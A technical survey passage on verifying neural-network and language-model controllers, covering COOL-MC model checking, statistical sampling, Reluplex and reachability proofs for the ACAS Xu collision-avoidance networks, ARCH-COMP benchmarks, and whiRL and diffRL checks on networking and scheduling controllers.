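In Crazy Climber, the two methods produce opposite results for the same network. The formula has no time limit, so a small chance of a wrong move at each step can make a collision certain in the long run. The relevant result depends on how the controller will choose its actions in operation. If it samples them, checking only the most likely actions doesn't reliably show how it will behave.

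The more accurate check takes longer, with the time for Avoidance rising from 1.5 seconds to 22 minutes. In all three games, the chain for the random policy also had as many states as the full MDP, presumably because PPO rarely reduces any action's probability to zero. These games therefore lack the saving in states that helped so much with the taxi.

### Language models as policies

Since COOL-MC needs only an action for each state, a large language model can replace the trained network. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) adds two components for this. An encoder turns the state into a prompt, which for Frozen Lake contains a description of the grid and the holes, the current square and an instruction to name an action. A parser then extracts the action from the answer, or uses a default action if it finds no valid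 one.

A language model's output is normally partly random, so the researchers fixed the random seeds to get the same answer to the same prompt every time. Each prompt contains only the current state, so the model has no memory of earlier steps. Storm checks the encoder, language model and parser together as one policy, so rewording the prompt produces a different policy and requires a new check.

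In October 2025, they reported results for five small open models, next to policies from deep Q-learning:

| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls into the water | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | No result within 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n, E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral, 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
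| Deep Q-learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral's 0 on Frozen Lake, apparently the best result in its column, comes from a chain with only 4 states and 10 transitions. A model that answers "up" on every square of the top row would produce this chain. The agent would then slide left and right forever, never falling and never reaching the frisbee. The formula covered only falling, so the check could not show that the agent never reaches the frisbee.

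These models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers did not optimise the prompts, so the scores are weak evidence of what larger models could do. Speed is a more general problem. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and building its 17-state chain for Frozen Lake took more than four hours, or about 15 minutes per state. At that rate, a million states would take almost 30 years.

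### Bridges and blood platelets

Two preprints from March 2026 study planning problems rather than games. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), a study of bridge maintenance, models three bridges over 20 years. Each bridge has a condition from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent). Every year the controller chooses no action, minor maintenance, major maintenance or replacement for each bridge, within a budget of 10 units that is refilled every four years. If the network picks a combination that exceeds the budget, the program substitutes the first affordable one in its list. Storm checks the policy with this rule included.

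The full MDP has 156,579 states and 50.9 million transitions, while the chain has 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions. Building and checking the chain took 51 seconds. Under the trained policy, the probability that at least one bridge fails within the 20 years is 3.55%, although another policy reduces it to 0. Most of the transition probabilities are invented, so neither failure probability describes real bridges.

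Gross also used remapping to look for a specific fault. He altered the network's input so that the year always fell in the last four years of the planning period, while the bridges aged as before. The failure probability more than doubled, to 7.5%. The network had evidently learned to save on maintenance near the end, because a bridge failure after year 20 does not reduce its reward. By contrast, grouping the first bridge's condition values into three levels changed the failure probability only from 3.547% to 3.542%.

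*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) studies platelet stocks at a Dutch blood bank. Platelets expire after about five days, and the controller decides how much to order on each weekday without knowing the demand. The reduction in states is much larger here, from an MDP with 1,684,220 states to a chain with 5,209. The probability that the stock runs out within 200 steps, or 100 days, is 2.9%.

Temporal logic can also show how it runs out. Gross asked for the probability that the stock stays at 5 units or more until the moment it is empty:

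P=? [stock ≥ 5 U≤200 empty] = 0.015

About half of all stock-outs therefore happen in a single jump, without a period of low stock that would warn the staff.

Storm could still solve the full platelet model, and the lowest achievable stock-out probability is about 3 · 10⁻¹⁰. The learned policy's probability is almost a hundred million times higher. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the optimum ignores waste, which the learner also had to limit. Still, for a model of this size, an engineer could use the model checker to compute a policy directly. Gross argues that a learned policy can still be checked in larger models for which computing the optimum is infeasible. The argument for the method depends on those larger models, but neither study includes one. Both studies also check a deterministic policy, although PPO learns action probabilities, so the results need not hold for a controller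 that samples its actions.

### Weights written by a language model

In the weight-space study, a language model doesn't choose the actions itself but writes the weights of a small network that does. It receives the PRISM model, the formula and the shape of the network, and returns a list of numbers. This can work because networks with standard ReLU units, which compute relu(z) = max(0, z), can express simple rules exactly. For a whole number f, such as a fuel level, two units give

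relu(f − c + 1) − relu(f − c) = 1 if f ≥ c, and 0 otherwise.

Further units can combine such tests into a rule like "if the fuel is below 4 and the taxi is at the station, refuel".

Gross then lets the language model correct its network in two stages of up to five rounds each. In the first, the language model receives a list of states in which the network does not choose an optimal action, and edits the weights. In the second, COOL-MC checks the network. If the formula fails, the language model receives the computed probability and a sample of the network's decisions, and tries again.

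The main experiment had 18 runs, three for each combination of two language models and three environments. All 18 networks reached the optimal probability at the first attempt, so none needed repair using the checker's feedback. Six further runs used a stricter requirement, under which the taxi must complete two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger while its fuel is below 4 units. All six produced a network that satisfies this requirement, but one needed the checker's feedback.

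That run shows that other measures of quality can be misleading. The first network satisfied the requirement with probability 1 but chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. Correcting the network using the list of states raised this share to 98.4% but reduced the probability of satisfying the requirement to 0. Most of the early mistakes must have been in states that didn't matter for the requirement, while at least one of the few remaining mistakes was on the taxi's route. After one round of feedback from the checker, the probability returned to 1.

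A check also verifies only the property stated in its formula. Of six taxi networks that completed two jobs with certainty, four also completed a third job with certainty and two never did.

The experiments are small, with at most 16,496 states and two hidden layers of 32 units. The PRISM models are public, and Gross notes that the language models may have been trained on them.

### Sampling instead of computing

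Statistical model checking runs the policy many times in the model and counts how often the property holds, so it doesn't need to build a chain. Researchers call the method deep statistical model checking when the policy is a neural network. MoGym, a tool by Timo Gros and other researchers, takes this approach and builds on a set of verification tools called Modest. Dennis Gross and colleagues regard MoGym as related to their own tool, COOL-MC, and name lumping and remapping as the main features that set COOL-MC apart.

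The number of runs needed follows from Hoeffding's inequality. If p is the true probability and p̂ is the share of n independent runs in which the property holds, then

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²).

For an error of at most ε = 0.01 with 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 · 0.01²) ≈ 18,445.

This formula does not depend on the number of states. Estimating the probability of a collision within 100 steps from 18,445 runs takes at most 1.8 million evaluations of the network on a grid of any size, and the program has to store only the current state. On the 12 × 12 grid, COOL-MC needed nearly 3 million evaluations to build a chain that Storm could not check. Sampling also works with continuous states and with simulators whose transition probabilities are not written down.

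One disadvantage of sampling is that reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.001 takes a hundred times as many runs, about 1.8 million. Sampling also can't produce the lowest and highest probabilities for a lumped policy, because each run follows only one of the permitted actions at every step. And because runs have to end, sampling can't directly test formulas like the patrol robot's.

Rare events are the hardest to estimate from sampled runs. In the bridge model, the policy exhausts its budget with probability 1.17 · 10⁻⁶, so there is a 98% chance that 18,445 runs would never show it. An engineer who saw no such event could conclude, with 95% confidence, that the probability is below about 0.016%. That bound is enough if the requirement is "at most 1%", but estimating the probability itself to within 10% would take roughly 330 million runs. COOL-MC built and checked the chain in under a minute.

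Small probabilities can matter when comparing two versions of a policy. Gross replaced every minor repair in the bridge policy with a major one, and the probability of exhausting the budget rose to 2.2 · 10⁻⁵, about 19 times the original value. A sample of 18,445 runs of the new version would still have a two-in-three chance of containing no exhausted budget, so the two policies would probably look the same.

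## The aircraft collision-avoidance networks of ACAS Xu

COOL-MC runs the network once in every reachable state, so it can't check a controller whose inputs are real numbers such as distances and speeds. The best-known networks of this kind belong to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The aircraft carrying the system, the ownship, measures the position and speed of another aircraft, the intruder. Once a second, the system either advises the ownship to turn or reports no conflict.

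Marzari and colleagues call a check on such a controller "step-wise" if it tests whether the network gives acceptable advice in a given set of situations, and "multi-step" if it tests whether an aircraft that keeps following the advice can end up in a collision. Step-wise checks need only the network, but multi-step checks also need a model of how the aircraft move.

### From a lookup table to 45 networks

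The designers of ACAS X, the family to which ACAS Xu belongs, modelled encounters between aircraft as an MDP and looked for a policy that makes collisions unlikely without causing too many unnecessary alerts. They solved the MDP by dynamic programming, the group of methods that includes value iteration. The solution is a table with a score for every advisory in every state of a grid. For ACAS Xu the table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a problem for certified aircraft electronics.

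*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2018) describes how to replace the table with a neural network. The network learns from the table's entries, using a loss function that penalizes errors asymmetrically so that the network preserves the table's ranking of the advisories. Because this method is dynamic programming followed by supervised learning, these networks learned without trying out actions, unlike the learners in the earlier cases. They are still neural policies for an MDP, and checking the finished weights works the same way however they were trained.

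The system has seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading relative to the ownship, the two aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The prototype has a separate network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time, so there are 45 networks, each taking the other five inputs. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units and returns five scores, one for each possible advisory: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Together, the networks need less than 3 megabytes.

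These networks are an early research prototype. ACAS Xu has its own minimum operational performance standards, cited in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). The proofs and failures described here do not apply to equipment built to those standards.

### How Reluplex looks for a counterexample

Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulation can't rule out a wrong advisory for an untested input. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a solver that can do so by searching a whole region of inputs for one that violates the property. If the solver shows that there is none, the property holds for every input in the region.

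Most of a network consists of weighted sums, which are linear equations. The exceptions are the ReLU units, which have two cases each. An active unit has an input of at least 0 and outputs that input. An inactive unit has an input of at most 0 and outputs 0. Once every unit's case is fixed, only linear constraints remain, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for such constraints, can decide whether they have a solution. However, 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 · 10⁹⁰.

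Reluplex avoids most of these combinations by extending the simplex method. It starts from values that violate some constraints and repairs the violations one at a time, including ReLU units with the wrong output. Katz and colleagues illustrate this by checking whether a network that computes relu(x) + relu(−x) can output 0.5 or more for some x between 0 and 1.

1. All values start at 0. The output is too small, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
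2. The output must equal the sum of the two units, so Reluplex raises the first unit's output to 0.5.
3. That unit now has an output of 0.5 but an input of 0, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5.
4. The unit's input must equal x, so x becomes 0.5 and the second unit's input becomes −0.5. The second unit's output is already 0, so every constraint holds and x = 0.5 is a solution.

The solver never had to choose between cases. It does so only after it has repaired the same unit five times.

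Suppose the output must stay below 0.5 for every x between −0.4 and 0.4. If the first unit is active, x is at least 0, the second unit's output is 0, and the total is x, which is at most 0.4. If the first unit is inactive, x is at most 0 and the total is −x, which is also at most 0.4. Neither case contains a counterexample, so the property holds. Splitting on one unit also determined the other. Similarly, on the aircraft networks, splitting on about 10% of the units often determined all the rest.

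This doesn't work equally well on every network, because the general problem is NP-complete. To prove this, Katz and colleagues turn logical formulas into networks. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 (false) or 1 (true), then

1 − relu(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

is 1 if at least one of them is true and 0 otherwise. A network can compute this for every clause of a formula and add up the results. The sum equals the number of clauses exactly when the whole formula is true. A verifier that was fast on all ReLU networks would therefore also be fast at deciding whether such formulas can be true, and nobody knows a method that always is.

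### Propagating bounds

Another kind of verifier computes bounds layer by layer. In the example with x between −0.4 and 0.4, each unit's output lies between 0 and 0.4, so the verifier bounds their total between 0 and 0.8. This range is an over-approximation, which contains every output the network can produce but also impossible ones, because the calculation ignores that the two units can't both be positive. The true maximum is 0.4, but a bound of 0.8 can't prove that the output stays below 0.5.

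Splitting the input range solves the problem here. For x between −0.4 and 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the total is at most 0.4. The other half of the range gives the same bound. In the worst case, though, the number of pieces grows exponentially.

Marzari and colleagues list current tools of both kinds. Marabou extends Reluplex. α,β-CROWN propagates linear bounds, which are usually tighter than plain intervals, and splits either the inputs or the cases of individual units. The yearly VNN-COMP competition compares tools on step-wise properties. All but one of the formal methods in the survey's table are step-wise. The exception uses a certificate, which is a function over states. Checking that this function meets certain conditions proves a property without following individual runs.

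### What Katz and colleagues proved

They checked ten properties of the prototype. The table shows five of them.

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder close, straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no result for 4 |
| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated in 35 |
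| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No result |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |

The other five properties held on every network checked. Proving the first property in the table took just under eight hours in total, and the 41 proofs in the second row took more than four and a half days. The 35 violations were acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. The violation in the last row was an input for which a network's output did not match the ACAS Xu lookup table. Simulations had already indicated this discrepancy, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining.

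These proofs could be wrong because Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers. It monitors the accumulated error, but Katz and colleagues state that this does not guarantee a correct result. In a later comparison on another task, Reluplex reported three actions that occurred only just outside the region it was supposed to check.

### A correct advisory that comes too late

The proof of the first property in the table shows that the network always advises a turn when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and almost exactly head-on, with speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the ownship and 960 for the intruder. The distance between the aircraft shrinks by about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. Even an immediate strong turn moves the ownship only about 20 feet sideways in that time. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, the turn is useless because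 they will still pass well within 500 feet of each other, which counts as a near mid-air collision.

The system would have had to act many seconds earlier to avoid this encounter. Whether it acts that early depends on where each turn takes the aircraft and which advisory the networks give next. A solver could check this by copying the network once for every second of flight, but each copy would add 300 ReLU units.

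In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) put the aircraft's motion into the property instead. They work out the regions where each advisory is safe and approximate them with linear boundaries. Reluplex then checks whether the network ever gives an advisory outside its safe region. This check found thousands of counterexamples in networks trained from a made-up policy of the same type.

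### Following the reachable states forwards

A direct check of the closed loop computes which states the aircraft and the controller can reach together. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, do this in three steps:

1. They divide the state space into cells, and a tool such as Reluplex finds every action that the network might choose somewhere in each cell.
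2. For each cell and each of these actions, they compute a region that contains all possible next states, including the effects of disturbances up to a chosen size.
3. Every cell that this region touches counts as reachable, and the procedure continues from there.

The result is an over-approximation because the method assumes that any action found in a cell can occur anywhere in it, and counts a whole cell as reachable even if the aircraft can reach only one corner. If no unsafe cell is reachable, the system is safe, but a reachable unsafe cell may mean only that the cells are too large.

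Their worked example is the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough momentum to climb one of them. As with ACAS Xu, they solved an MDP and trained a network on the solution, and the network matched the solution on 97.8% of actions. They then had to show that the car reaches the top from every starting state. Whenever a cell appeared among its own successors, they could not rule out that the car would stay there forever, so they split the cell, ending up with 341,523 cells. Over time the reachable set shrank to the top of the hill, which proves that the car always gets there. The proof still holds with disturbances of up to a quarter of the engine's full power.

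They also tried to find the possible actions by running the network on 100 random points in each cell, but this missed one action in one cell. The bound-propagation tool ReluVal missed none and took 73 seconds, while Reluplex took almost 16 hours.

Julian and Kochenderfer also applied the method to an aircraft problem inspired by ACAS X. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports that networks for horizontal or vertical manoeuvres can be proven safe if the aircraft's motion stays within certain bounds. Looser bounds allow potentially unsafe encounters, and the paper shows how to modify the controllers to restore the guarantee. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) models the motion as random instead, so its safety guarantees are probabilities that depend on the model being right.

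### Searching backwards from a collision

These systems were simpler than the ACAS Xu prototype. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the prototype's own networks over their full range of speeds, 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the ownship and 0 to 1,200 for the intruder.

They began by adding a step that rounds positions, speeds and the heading to a grid before they reach the networks, much like the remapped fuel gauge in COOL-MC. The networks then give a single advisory for each combination of grid cell, previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. Running the network once for each combination replaces a proof about the whole cell, however large the network is.

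The grid still has far too many cells to follow every encounter from its beginning. Bak and Tran therefore start from the near-collisions and work backwards:

1. They cover all near-collisions with small sets of states. Their first grid has steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, which gives 1,267,200 sets.
2. For each set, they calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the last advisory. The calculation is exact, because for a fixed rate of turn the equations of motion are linear and can run backwards.
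3. They run the networks on every grid cell that these earlier states touch, and keep only the cells in which a network really gives that advisory.
4. They repeat this until no cells remain or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active. In the second case, they have found a complete path from the start of an encounter to a near-collision.

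Such a path might exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran replay it with the original networks. They make the grid finer and search again if the aircraft miss each other in the replay.

Their assumptions favour the system. The sensors are perfect, the ownship follows each advisory instantly and exactly, and the intruder flies straight ahead at constant speed, so neither a sensor fault nor a slow pilot can explain a failure. Even so, the search usually found a near-collision within a minute, and the replay confirmed it without rounding.

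In one case, a fast intruder approaches an ownship that is too slow to get away, even though the system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range. A longer range might solve this. A second case is more worrying because the ownship is already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turns it back in. In a third, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the measured direction of the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. The two values mean the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

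Random simulation rarely finds such cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters under the same assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 near-collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, all 150 million encounters produced only about seven. The fastest ownship in these flew at 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a near-collision with the ownship flying at 964 feet per second.

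The failures are consistent with Julian's finding that the compressed system improved safety in simulations. A system can prevent many collisions and still cause a few that would not have happened without it, and comparing the total number of collisions with and without the system would not show those few.

Bak and Tran also proved, for part of the speed range, that the rounded system has no near-collisions. The proof applies when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and it required checking 3.7 million cases, which took 32 minutes. The favourable assumptions weaken this result, because a real intruder may turn. The proof also doesn't cover the original networks without rounding, and it checks the distance only once a second. A fast head-on intruder can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second, so it could pass through between two checks.

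### Closed-loop tools in 2026

ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition, has a category for closed-loop systems with neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers the category's eighth round, in which four tools worked on 12 benchmarks. One benchmark is VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises an aircraft to climb or descend. It has nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 units.

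The ownship starts about 130 feet above the intruder and is descending. For the next ten seconds, it must stay more than 100 feet above or below the intruder. After each advisory, the pilot can choose among several accelerations, but the tools fixed this choice in advance to either the middle acceleration or the worst one.

| Initial descent, feet per second | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
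|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

CORA and CROWN-Reach agree on all eight results, and JuliaReach confirms the four in the middle column, mostly within a fraction of a second. The aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally when a violation occurs, so a violation does not mean a collision. The networks also do not cause every violation. When the aircraft is descending at 28.5 feet per second, it sinks another 37 feet even with the strongest pull-up the benchmark permits. That leaves less than 96 feet between the two altitudes, so no advisory could have met the requirement.

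Other benchmarks show how much over-approximation still limits these tools. In one, a network has to bring a small four-rotor drone to a given height. CORA took 33 seconds to prove that it does. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and split the starting states into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach could prove it only for a starting range a hundred times narrower in each of six dimensions. No tool verified a spacecraft-docking controller trained by reinforcement learning, although the controller behaved well in simulations. CORA's computed set of reachable states grew so quickly that it could no longer rule out a violation.

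All the controllers in the competition are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and the set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025. How a network was trained can matter as much as the choice of tool. For a robot that has to drive around an obstacle, the organisers provide two controllers, one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and one trained using whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified the first in 412 seconds and the second in 2 seconds, while JuliaReach could verify only the second.

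## Video streaming, congestion control and job scheduling: searching several steps ahead

Copying a network once for every step, which would be costly with ACAS Xu, is practical for many smaller controllers in computer systems. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, present a tool called whiRL that makes such copies, and they apply it to three controllers trained by reinforcement learning:

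- Aurora (48 neurons) decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet.
- Pensieve (384 neurons) picks the resolution for the next few seconds of a video.
- DeepRM (20 neurons) decides which waiting job a computing cluster starts next.

The inputs to these controllers are quantities that experts selected, such as loss rates and download times, so an engineer can write requirements directly in terms of them. This would be much harder if the input were a camera image.

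### Two copies of a small controller

Suppose a controller sees the last two packet-loss rates, a and b, where b is newer. It computes y = 0.2 − a − b and raises its sending rate if y is positive. Both loss rates start at 0. The controller must never raise its sending rate when b is 0.15 or more.

Bounded model checking looks for a violation within the first k states of a run. A state here is an input to the network. Let I(x) mean that x is a possible first state, T(x, x′) that x′ can follow x, and B(x) that x is bad. For k = 2, the solver has to find states x₁ and x₂ that satisfy

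I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ (B(x₁) ∨ B(x₂)).

B, the negated requirement, depends on the network's output, so the solver needs one copy of the network for each state. whiRL joins the copies into one large network and passes it to Marabou together with the constraints.

In the example, x₁ is (0, 0) and x₂ is (0, c), where c is the next loss rate. If T lets c take any value between 0 and 1, c = 0.17 is a solution. The output is then 0.03, and the controller raises its rate despite a loss of 17%.

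This counterexample may be impossible in practice. If the loss rate on the real link never changes by more than 0.1 per step, c is at most 0.1 and the formula has no solution. A T that allows too much is conservative, so a result of "no violation" carries over to the real system, but someone has to check whether each counterexample can really happen. (Some methods refine the abstraction automatically after a false alarm.)

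A liveness property needs a different formula, because only an infinite run can violate it. whiRL looks for a loop without a good state. If G(x) means that x is good, the formula for k = 2 is

I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ ¬G(x₂) ∧ x₂ = x₁.

Larger values of k allow longer loops, but in the worst case the solver's work grows exponentially with the product of k and the number of neurons. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore start with a small k and increase it as time permits.

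### How much the models leave open

Aurora's input describes the result of each of its last ten decisions with three numbers: the trend in latency, the ratio of latency to the lowest latency so far, and the ratio of packets sent to packets received. T requires the next input to contain the same history shifted by one place, plus a new entry that fits the chosen sending rate. Any input can be the first, because a change of route can expose the controller to any conditions. T does not derive the new latency and loss from a link's capacity, so a counterexample may contain readings that no real link would produce.

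The shift also simplifies the search. If x₂ = x₁, all ten entries must be the same, so for k = 2 the solver only has to check constant histories.

For Pensieve, the transition relation T shifts the download history, records the chosen resolution and reduces the number of remaining video chunks by one. The conditions listed in the paper do not tie the playback buffer to the download times, so a counterexample could combine fast downloads with a buffer that never grows. The number of remaining chunks always falls, so no state can repeat and a search for loops would find nothing. Eliyahu and colleagues instead search for runs that end with a given number of consecutive states, none of them good, a check they call bounded liveness.

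For DeepRM, T updates the queue and the free resources. T did not affect the DeepRM results, because each of them concerns a single decision.

The researchers also had to change the controllers. Marabou could not handle Aurora's original activation function, so they replaced it with ReLU and retrained the network, which earned rewards similar to the original's. Pensieve and DeepRM normally output action probabilities, but the checked versions always take the most likely action. The same simplification reversed the result for the game Crazy Climber, so these verification results may not hold for controllers that choose actions at random. Some of the original systems also have hand-written rules that override the network.

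### What whiRL found

For Aurora, "excellent conditions" means that all ten entries have steady latency within 1% of the minimum and no packet loss. "Heavy loss" means that latency stays near its minimum but at least two packets are sent for every one that arrives, as happens on links with little buffer space.

| Controller | Requirement | Result | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Excellent conditions: eventually change the rate | No violation up to k = 10 | Seconds |
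| Aurora | Excellent conditions: eventually raise the rate | Violated at k = 2 | Seconds |
| Aurora | Heavy loss: lower the rate at once | Violated at k = 1 | Seconds |
| Aurora | Heavy loss: eventually lower the rate | No violation up to k = 8 | Seconds to hours |
| Pensieve | Fast downloads: do not stay at the lowest resolution | Violated for every k from 2 to 8 | Seconds to an hour |
| Pensieve | Slow downloads: do not stay above the lowest resolution | No violation for k from 2 to 8 | Seconds to an hour |
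| DeepRM | Half the resources free, five small jobs waiting: start one | Holds | Seconds |
| DeepRM | All resources free, one large job waiting: start it | Violated | Seconds |
| DeepRM | No resources free, five small jobs waiting: wait | Violated | Seconds |
| DeepRM | No resources free, five large jobs waiting: wait | Violated | Seconds |

In the first Aurora counterexample, the controller keeps lowering its sending rate under excellent conditions until it reaches the minimum, and stays there. In the second, it leaves its rate unchanged although losses are high and fluctuating. Pensieve's counterexample for k = 8 is a 36-second video in which every chunk after the first arrives at the lowest resolution, although each chunk downloads faster than it plays. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that this happens because the reward heavily penalises interruptions in playback.

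The result in the second DeepRM row is uncertain. Eliyahu and colleagues list that row's requirement as violated, but they also describe a requirement they proved, and that description fits the second row better than the first.

Finding no violation up to k = 8 does not prove that a requirement always holds. For Aurora's last requirement, the solver took hours at k = 7 and 8 and exceeded its 24-hour limit at k = 9. The search for loops also misses some violations at any k, because latencies and loss rates are real numbers and a run can continue forever without exactly repeating a state.

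Eliyahu and colleagues also used whiRL as an acceptance test during training. In Aurora's seven training episodes, the two requirements without a violation in the table already passed after the first episode, and the other two failed throughout. Pensieve showed the same pattern over ten episodes. More training of the same kind would probably not have fixed either controller.

### From k steps to all time

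In the example with two loss rates, assume again that the loss rate changes by at most 0.1 per step. The search with k = 2 found no violation, but it says nothing about the third state. A small change to the formula gives a proof for all time. The solver drops the condition I and looks for any state, reachable or not, that has a bad successor:

T(x₁, x₂) ∧ B(x₂).

Let x₁ = (a, b) and x₂ = (b, c). For x₂ to be bad, c must be at least 0.15 and b + c must be below 0.2. Then b is below 0.05, so c exceeds b by more than 0.1, which T forbids. No state has a bad successor, and the first state (0, 0) is not bad, so no run reaches a bad state.

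This is the simplest case of k-induction. If the solver does find a solution, x₁ may be a state that no run reaches, so the result is inconclusive and the next query adds another state before x₁. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) added k-induction to whiRL in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Version 2.0 alternates between bounded model checking, which can refute a property, and k-induction, which can prove it, and increases k until one of them succeeds or time runs out.

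To check liveness, the solver searches for k consecutive states that are not good, starting from any state. If there are none, no run can avoid good states forever. With k = 5, Amir and colleagues proved in about four and a half hours that Aurora eventually lowers its rate under persistent heavy loss. The proof also shows that Aurora lowers its rate at least once in any five consecutive decisions under heavy loss.

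Amir and colleagues also report a proof, found at k = 2 within seconds, that Aurora eventually raises its rate under excellent conditions. This contradicts the table. Repeating a loop that has no rate increase produces arbitrarily long sequences without one, so no k could give a proof for the same network and property. They write that they proved the property as the earlier paper formulated it, but do not explain the conflict. Until someone resolves it, neither verdict on this requirement is reliable.

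The proof for Pensieve took about 20 minutes and covers less than the requirement in the table. It shows only that the network does not pick the highest resolution when all eight past downloads took equally long, for download times from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds. It does not cover a connection that slows down in the middle of a video.

### Invariants

An invariant can make such proofs cheaper. It is a condition φ that holds in every possible first state and that every step preserves:

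I(x) → φ(x) and φ(x) ∧ T(x, x′) → φ(x′).

If no bad state satisfies φ, no run can reach a bad state. In the example, "a and b differ by at most 0.1" is an invariant. It holds for (0, 0), T preserves it, and every bad state violates it. The solver then only has to examine one copy of the network.

No algorithm can find a useful invariant in every case (the problem is undecidable), but whiRL 2.0 offers a partly automatic search. The user chooses a quantity, and the tool finds its critical value by binary search. Aurora sometimes lowers its rate under excellent conditions, so Amir and colleagues used this search to bound the size of the decrease in a single decision, which took a few seconds. They call the result an invariant, but it is a bound on one decision for a range of inputs. A proof about whole runs would still have to show that the steps preserve some condition.

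In a second search, the researchers looked for the loss levels at which Aurora always lowers its rate. They trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until all earned similar rewards. Some copies failed only when the highest ratio of sent to received packets in the history was at least twice the lowest. For other copies, failure depended on the actual values of the ratios. Controllers that earn similar rewards can therefore fail in different situations, so the results of checking one copy do not carry over to another.

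The DeepRM queries let the share of resources in use take any value from 0 to 100%. Within seconds, whiRL proved that with five identical jobs in the queue, the network always ranks starting the second job above waiting. This confirms the first DeepRM row of the table. It also shows that the network never waits in the situations covered by the last two rows, so the violations there are not rare exceptions.

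*Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) uses a similar search to guide training. Its tool measures how far the current network is from satisfying a property, adds a penalty based on that distance to the reward, and repeats training and checking until the solver proves every property. The guarantee comes from this final proof, because the penalty alone does not ensure that the properties hold.

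### Comparing two decisions

The requirements in the table specify both a situation and the right action. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, argue that such checks cover few of the possible inputs and that someone has to identify the situations worth checking. They compare two decisions of the same policy instead. For every input x in a large region and every permitted change s, a property has the form

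f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d,

where π is the policy, f compares the two actions and d is a tolerance. They study two kinds:

- *Robustness:* |π(x + s) − π(x)| ≤ d, where s changes each input by at most ε. A small measurement error must not cause a large change in the action.
- *Monotonicity:* for example, π(x + s) − π(x) ≤ d, where s only increases the loss rate. More loss must not lead to a noticeably higher sending rate.

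Nobody has to specify the right sending rate for any input, which helps in reinforcement learning because the best action is usually unknown.

The diffRL framework also gives the solver two copies of the network, but x and x + s are alternative inputs at one moment, not consecutive states. A proof therefore covers many situations but only one decision in each. To make the query easier to solve, diffRL splits it into cases that compare particular outputs of the two copies. For example, Pensieve chooses among six bitrates, so the rule that better throughput must never lower the bitrate can fail in 15 ways, one for each pair of a higher bitrate at x and a lower one at x + s.

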